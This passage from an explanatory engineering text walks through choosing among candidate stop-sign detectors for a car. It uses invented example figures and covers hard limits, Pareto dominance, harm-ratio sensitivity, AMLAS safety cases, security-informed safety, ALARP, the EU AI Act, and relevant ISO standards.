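For the second step, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. Suppose a detector misses 5.0% of signs after training on 50,000 images and 3.5% after training on 100,000. If each doubling of the data keeps removing 30% of the misses, reaching 2.8% would take about 154,000 images. The team can then compare the cost of 54,000 more images with the cost of handling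 the errors elsewhere, such as with a map of known stop signs. The estimate assumes that the new images are as varied as the old ones and that the curve does not flatten.

The limits need checking too, because a precise number can have a weak basis. Paterson and colleagues describe two checks. Experts can review the limits, or the team can simulate a system that exactly meets them. For the stop-sign detector, the simulated car would miss signs in 5% of frames, with the misses clustered as they are on real roads. If the car drives through junctions without stopping, 5% is too lenient. The National Academies also suggest that several teams derive the requirements independently. If one team arrives at 5% and another at 2%, they should resolve the difference before anyone tests a model against either number.

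### Five candidate detectors

The figures in this example are invented. Missed detections are the share of frames with a stop sign within 80 metres in which the detector does not find the sign. False detections are the share of frames without a stop sign in which the detector reports one. The tolerated fog level is the highest level, on the scale used in the fog check, at which mean average precision stays at 0.90 or above.

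| Detector | Missed detections | False detections | Tolerated fog level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | at most 5% | under 1% | at least 0.50 | |
| A | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.45 | Fails in fog |
| B | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.55 | Remains |
| C | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.52 | Dominated by B |
| D | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.70 | Misses too many signs |
| E | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.51 | Remains |

A misses the fewest signs but fails the fog limit. D is the best of the five in fog and on false detections, but it misses more than 5% of signs. C passes every limit, but B is better on all three measures, so B is preferable to C however the harms are weighed. E misses fewer signs than B but makes more false detections and tolerates less fog.

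The team should apply the limits before it looks for dominated options. Suppose a sixth detector beat B on all three measures but took 60 milliseconds per frame, when the car allows 33. A team that looked for dominated options first would discard B in favor of the sixth detector, then have to reject that one too because it exceeds the time limit.

To choose between B and E, the team counts the errors each makes on a typical stretch of road. Suppose 10,000 of every million frames have a stop sign in range.

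| Per million frames | B | E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detections (of 10,000) | 350 | 280 | E has 70 fewer |
| False detections (of 990,000) | 3,960 | 7,920 | E has 3,960 more |

Compared with B, E adds about 57 false detections for every miss it avoids (3,960/70). E is better if a missed detection does more than about 57 times as much harm as a false one; otherwise B is.

### How sensitive the choice is

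The harm ratio is hard to estimate because it depends on how often a missed sign leads to a collision at a junction, how often a false detection leads to a rear-end collision, and how serious the injuries are in each case. Suppose the team's experts agree only that a miss does between 20 and 150 times as much harm as a false detection. The break-even ratio of 57 lies inside this range, so the estimate does not settle the choice.

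The break-even ratio is itself uncertain. If s is the share of frames with a sign in range,

break-even ratio = (difference in false detection rate / difference in miss rate) × (1 − s)/s

The difference in miss rates comes from a limited test. Suppose the test contained 4,000 signs, one frame for each. E found 66 signs that B missed, and B found 38 that E missed, so E missed 28 fewer signs overall, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(66 + 38), or about 10 signs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

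| Assumption changed | Break-even ratio | Better detector if a miss does 20 to 150 times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | Depends on the harm ratio |
| Signs in range in 3% of frames | 18 | E |
| Signs in range in 0.1% of frames | 571 | B |
| E's miss rate lower by only 0.2 points | 198 | B |
| E's miss rate lower by 1.2 points | 33 | Depends on the harm ratio |

The choice therefore depends heavily on where the car drives. E suits a town with a stop sign at every other junction, while B suits long country roads. A larger test would narrow the interval for the miss rates, but it would not show how many signs the car will pass.

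The team should also check how securely each detector passes the limits. E's false detection rate is 0.8%, close to the 1% limit, and the upper end of its Wilson interval falls below 1% only if the test included at least 9,500 independent frames without a sign. E passes the fog limit by only 0.01, so if repeated measurements differ by 0.02, the team has not shown that E passes. B passes both limits by wider margins than E, but its margin on missed signs is narrower.

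All these figures are for single frames, but the car brakes only after several frames agree, so the team should repeat the comparison with complete approaches to signs. Suppose it replays 100,000 approaches and the drives between them through the decision component. B fails to confirm 400 signs and causes 20 false stops, while E fails to confirm 310 and causes 50. E now misses 90 fewer signs than B but causes 30 more false stops, so it is better unless a false stop does more than three times as much harm as a missed sign, which few experts would expect at a road junction.

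The frame count and the count of whole approaches can therefore support opposite choices, and the count of whole approaches is closer to what happens on the road. If the decision component is not finished, the team cannot run the replay yet. The team might then choose B provisionally, because it has larger margins in fog and on false detections, and record the replay as a test that could reverse the decision.

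### What a single score can hide

Choosing the detector with the highest single score, such as mean average precision, is simpler but can select one that fails a requirement. Suppose one detector keeps a precision of 1.0 until it has found 93% of the signs and finds no more at any threshold. Its average precision is 1.0 × 0.93 = 0.93. Another keeps a precision of 0.94 until it has found 96%, which gives 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.90. Both meet MLR1, but the first, despite its higher score, cannot find the 95% of signs that SR1 requires.

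Weighted scores have the same weakness. The next table shows the five detectors' combined scores under two sets of weights, with each measure first rescaled so that the best detector gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Detector | Few misses | Few false detections | Fog | Equal weights | 80% weight on misses, 10% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
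| B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, detector D ranks first, but it misses too many signs. If a team responds by putting most of the weight on misses, A ranks first, but it fails in fog. In a weighted sum, a large enough advantage elsewhere can offset any failure, so changing the weights only changes which failures are outweighed.

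*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) aims to make trustworthiness scores depend less on one arbitrary set of weights. The method draws many sets of weights at random, finds the model that scores best under each, and selects the one that wins most often. A user who cares more about robustness can make weights that favour it more likely to be drawn. Steinle tested the method on published evaluations of large language models. In one, GPT-4 won with weights that favoured robustness, while Llama-2 won with equal weights.

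Steinle objects to Pareto filtering because it leaves too many models. In his tests, it never removed more than 48% of the candidates, whereas his method always produced a single winner. About half of the Pareto-optimal models did not win with any of 100 million sets of weights. A balanced model can lose every time because a weighted sum tends to favour models that are outstanding at something.

If every mix of weights is equally likely, D wins about 65% of the draws among the five detectors, but a winning model is of little use as a safety component if it fails a limit. Steinle accepts that the context can impose hard constraints, and gives the example of an intrusion alarm whose warnings are perfectly accurate but come too late. Once the models that fail such constraints are excluded, random weights are a reasonable way to test how much the choice among the rest depends on anyone's preferences.

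Comparing B and E by harm also uses a weighted sum. It is easier to defend because each weight stands for something experts can estimate and an assessor can dispute, and because both detectors have already met the limits.

### The decision in the AMLAS safety case

AMLAS places this decision in its fourth stage, model learning. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to train many candidate models, keep those that meet the safety requirements on the internal test data, and choose one by weighing the remaining trade-offs. For the stop-sign detector, they suggest plotting the candidates by missed and false detections and choosing a Pareto-optimal one, which requires developers to consider what happens to the car after each kind of error. Paterson and colleagues do not say how to compare the two harms, so calculating the break-even ratio is an addition to the method.

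The safety case then needs a two-part argument that the model's development was sufficient. The first part is that the selected model meets the safety requirements on the internal test data, with the test results as evidence. The second is that the development approach was sound, which is supported by separate claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process. The evidence for these three claims is the model development log, where developers record each decision and the reasons for it.

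In their example, Paterson and colleagues log two decisions: choosing YOLO because it has worked in other driving systems, and starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck because the road scenes are similar. When developers make a decision for reasons other than safety, such as the cost of training, they have to show that it does not prevent the model from meeting its safety requirements.

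For the choice between B and E, the log entry could contain:

- the results of all five detectors, with the threshold, the data version and the number of signs tested;
- each limit, the hazard it comes from and the date on which the team fixed it;
- the reasons for rejecting A, C and D;
- the estimated harm ratio of 20 to 150, who estimated it, and any expert who disagreed;
- the attempts to remove the conflict, with their costs;
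- the reason for choosing B, which is that the harm estimate does not settle the matter and B has more room in fog and on false detections;
- the findings that would reopen the decision.

The last item needs numbers, because an entry such as "review if circumstances change" is too vague to give anyone a reason to act. The team could reconsider E if more than 3% of frames from where the cars will drive have a stop sign in range, or if E does better in the replay of whole approaches. It would have to reconsider B if B misses more than 5% of signs in any condition the requirements cover.

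The chosen model will probably perform worse than its internal test results suggest. Suppose forty detectors each have a true miss rate of 3.5%, and the team tests each on 1,000 signs. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the best of the forty will appear to miss only about 2.2% by chance. The team therefore has to base its final claims about the detector's performance on the verification data. If B fails verification, the team should test E on a new verification set, because the old one has influenced the selection.

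### Security in the same safety case

A safety case that considers only accidental errors can also justify the wrong choice. *Security Informed Safety*, by Netkachova and Bloomfield, argues that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing unless it considers the effect of security. They work for Adelard, a British safety consultancy that sells such assessments, and their article gives examples rather than measured results. The central argument is still sound, because an attack can invalidate evidence about how often a component fails by accident.

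They structure the case as claims, arguments and evidence, and divide the top claim much as AMLAS does. For example, "The detector is safe enough to use" might lead to separate claims about ordinary roads, altered signs, poisoned training data and software updates. Netkachova and Bloomfield list areas that need more scrutiny once attackers are considered, including the supply chain, the independence of safety barriers, and protections that weaken as attackers become more capable. A claim about resistance to attack therefore needs a review date, even if nothing in the car changes.

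Netkachova and Bloomfield also describe a conflict in industrial systems. Many of these systems stop when something goes wrong, which is safe in an accident but lets an attacker shut them down easily. A car that stops for every stop sign has a similar weakness, since anyone with a printed sign can halt it. The false detection rates of 0.4% and 0.8% do not measure this threat, and the detector that makes fewer accidental mistakes may be easier to fool. The team should test B and E with printed signs on bridges, vans and clothing, and add the results to the comparison.

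Such tests replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test or simulation. The team has to justify that step by showing that the simulated system, its use and its environment are realistic. In 2013, for example, a speaker at a security conference hijacked an aeroplane in a flight simulator using a phone, and claimed that he could do the same to a real one. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that proper analysis would have shown that the simulated conditions did not match certified aircraft systems. A claim that a detector is safe because it resisted attacks in a simulator needs the same justification.

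Considering safety and security together also reduces cost. If separate teams write the safety case and the security case, they may discover a conflict only when both cases are nearly complete, and the developers then have to redesign the system.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A developer who meets every limit may still have to reduce risk further. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and engineers call the resulting level of risk ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

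The test favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does. Suppose the 54,000 additional images would cost £270,000. If missing fewer signs would prevent injuries valued at £1 million over the life of the cars, the team clearly has to collect the images. If the benefit is £200,000, the images would fail an ordinary comparison, but a cost 1.35 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the team should probably still collect them. If the benefit is £5,000, the cost is 54 times as large and the team can reasonably decline. The law sets no single number at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

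When choosing between B and E under ALARP, the team cannot defend B merely by showing that it meets the limits if an affordable measure would reduce its misses. The team also needs evidence about the measures it rejected, which is another reason to log them with their costs. A detector that fails a limit is still unacceptable under ALARP, because some risks are too high to accept, however much money that would save.

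### What laws and standards require

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, in the text that applied on 27 July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider the effects of applying the Act's requirements together, including how they interact, and to achieve "an appropriate balance" among the measures that fulfil them. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. This supports setting the limits before comparing the candidates.

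The articles on individual requirements use similarly open wording:

- Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, according to the European Commission's *Article 10*.
- Systems need "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", so that the people using them can interpret their outputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the wording).
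- The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

None of them gives a number or states which requirement comes first. A detailed explanation may help meet Article 13 but also make the model easier to copy, while Article 15 requires measures against attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. The provider has to find the balance. It also has to state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used, so users can see at least part of the result.

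Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It tells providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then to control those they cannot eliminate, and then to inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using the ALARP principle to interpret acceptable risk. This academic proposal does not fully match the article's wording, because technical feasibility does not obviously allow a provider to reject 54,000 images because of their price. However, the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce.

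Most providers have some time before these duties apply. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. A hospital's chest-scan model would normally belong to this second group.

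The stop-sign detector is treated differently because motor vehicles, like civil aviation, appear in Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). For high-risk systems related to those products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* limits the Act mainly to its classification rule and some closing articles. Articles 9, 10, 13 and 15 therefore do not bind the car's developer directly, but the EU's vehicle rules can still apply their content to the developer.

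In aviation, for example, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes these detailed specifications as a general framework for AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers the same two levels of automation. The specifications may eventually leave aircraft developers less freedom than the Act's general wording does, but the proposed version is not binding.

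International standards give engineers more technical help. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report, describes properties, risk factors and methods for three situations: AI performs a safety function, conventional software guards equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to develop a safety function. The stop-sign detector belongs to the first. The report informs developers but sets no requirements, so they must decide for themselves how to balance conflicting demands. A planned series with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to add requirements in Part 1. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

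ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, is the more specific document for road vehicles. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning and includes measures for properties such as accuracy, completeness and balance. A team can use the series to define how it counts omitted stop signs, and ISO/PAS 8800 to organise the safety work around that count, but it still has to derive the acceptable number of omissions from its own hazards.

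*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), divides assurance into ten areas, including data, security and human factors. It expects the safety case to examine how these areas affect one another. It also warns that engineers have not yet agreed on good practice for AI, and that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law. Developers who cite such guidance therefore still have to justify their chosen balance between requirements with evidence from the system itself.
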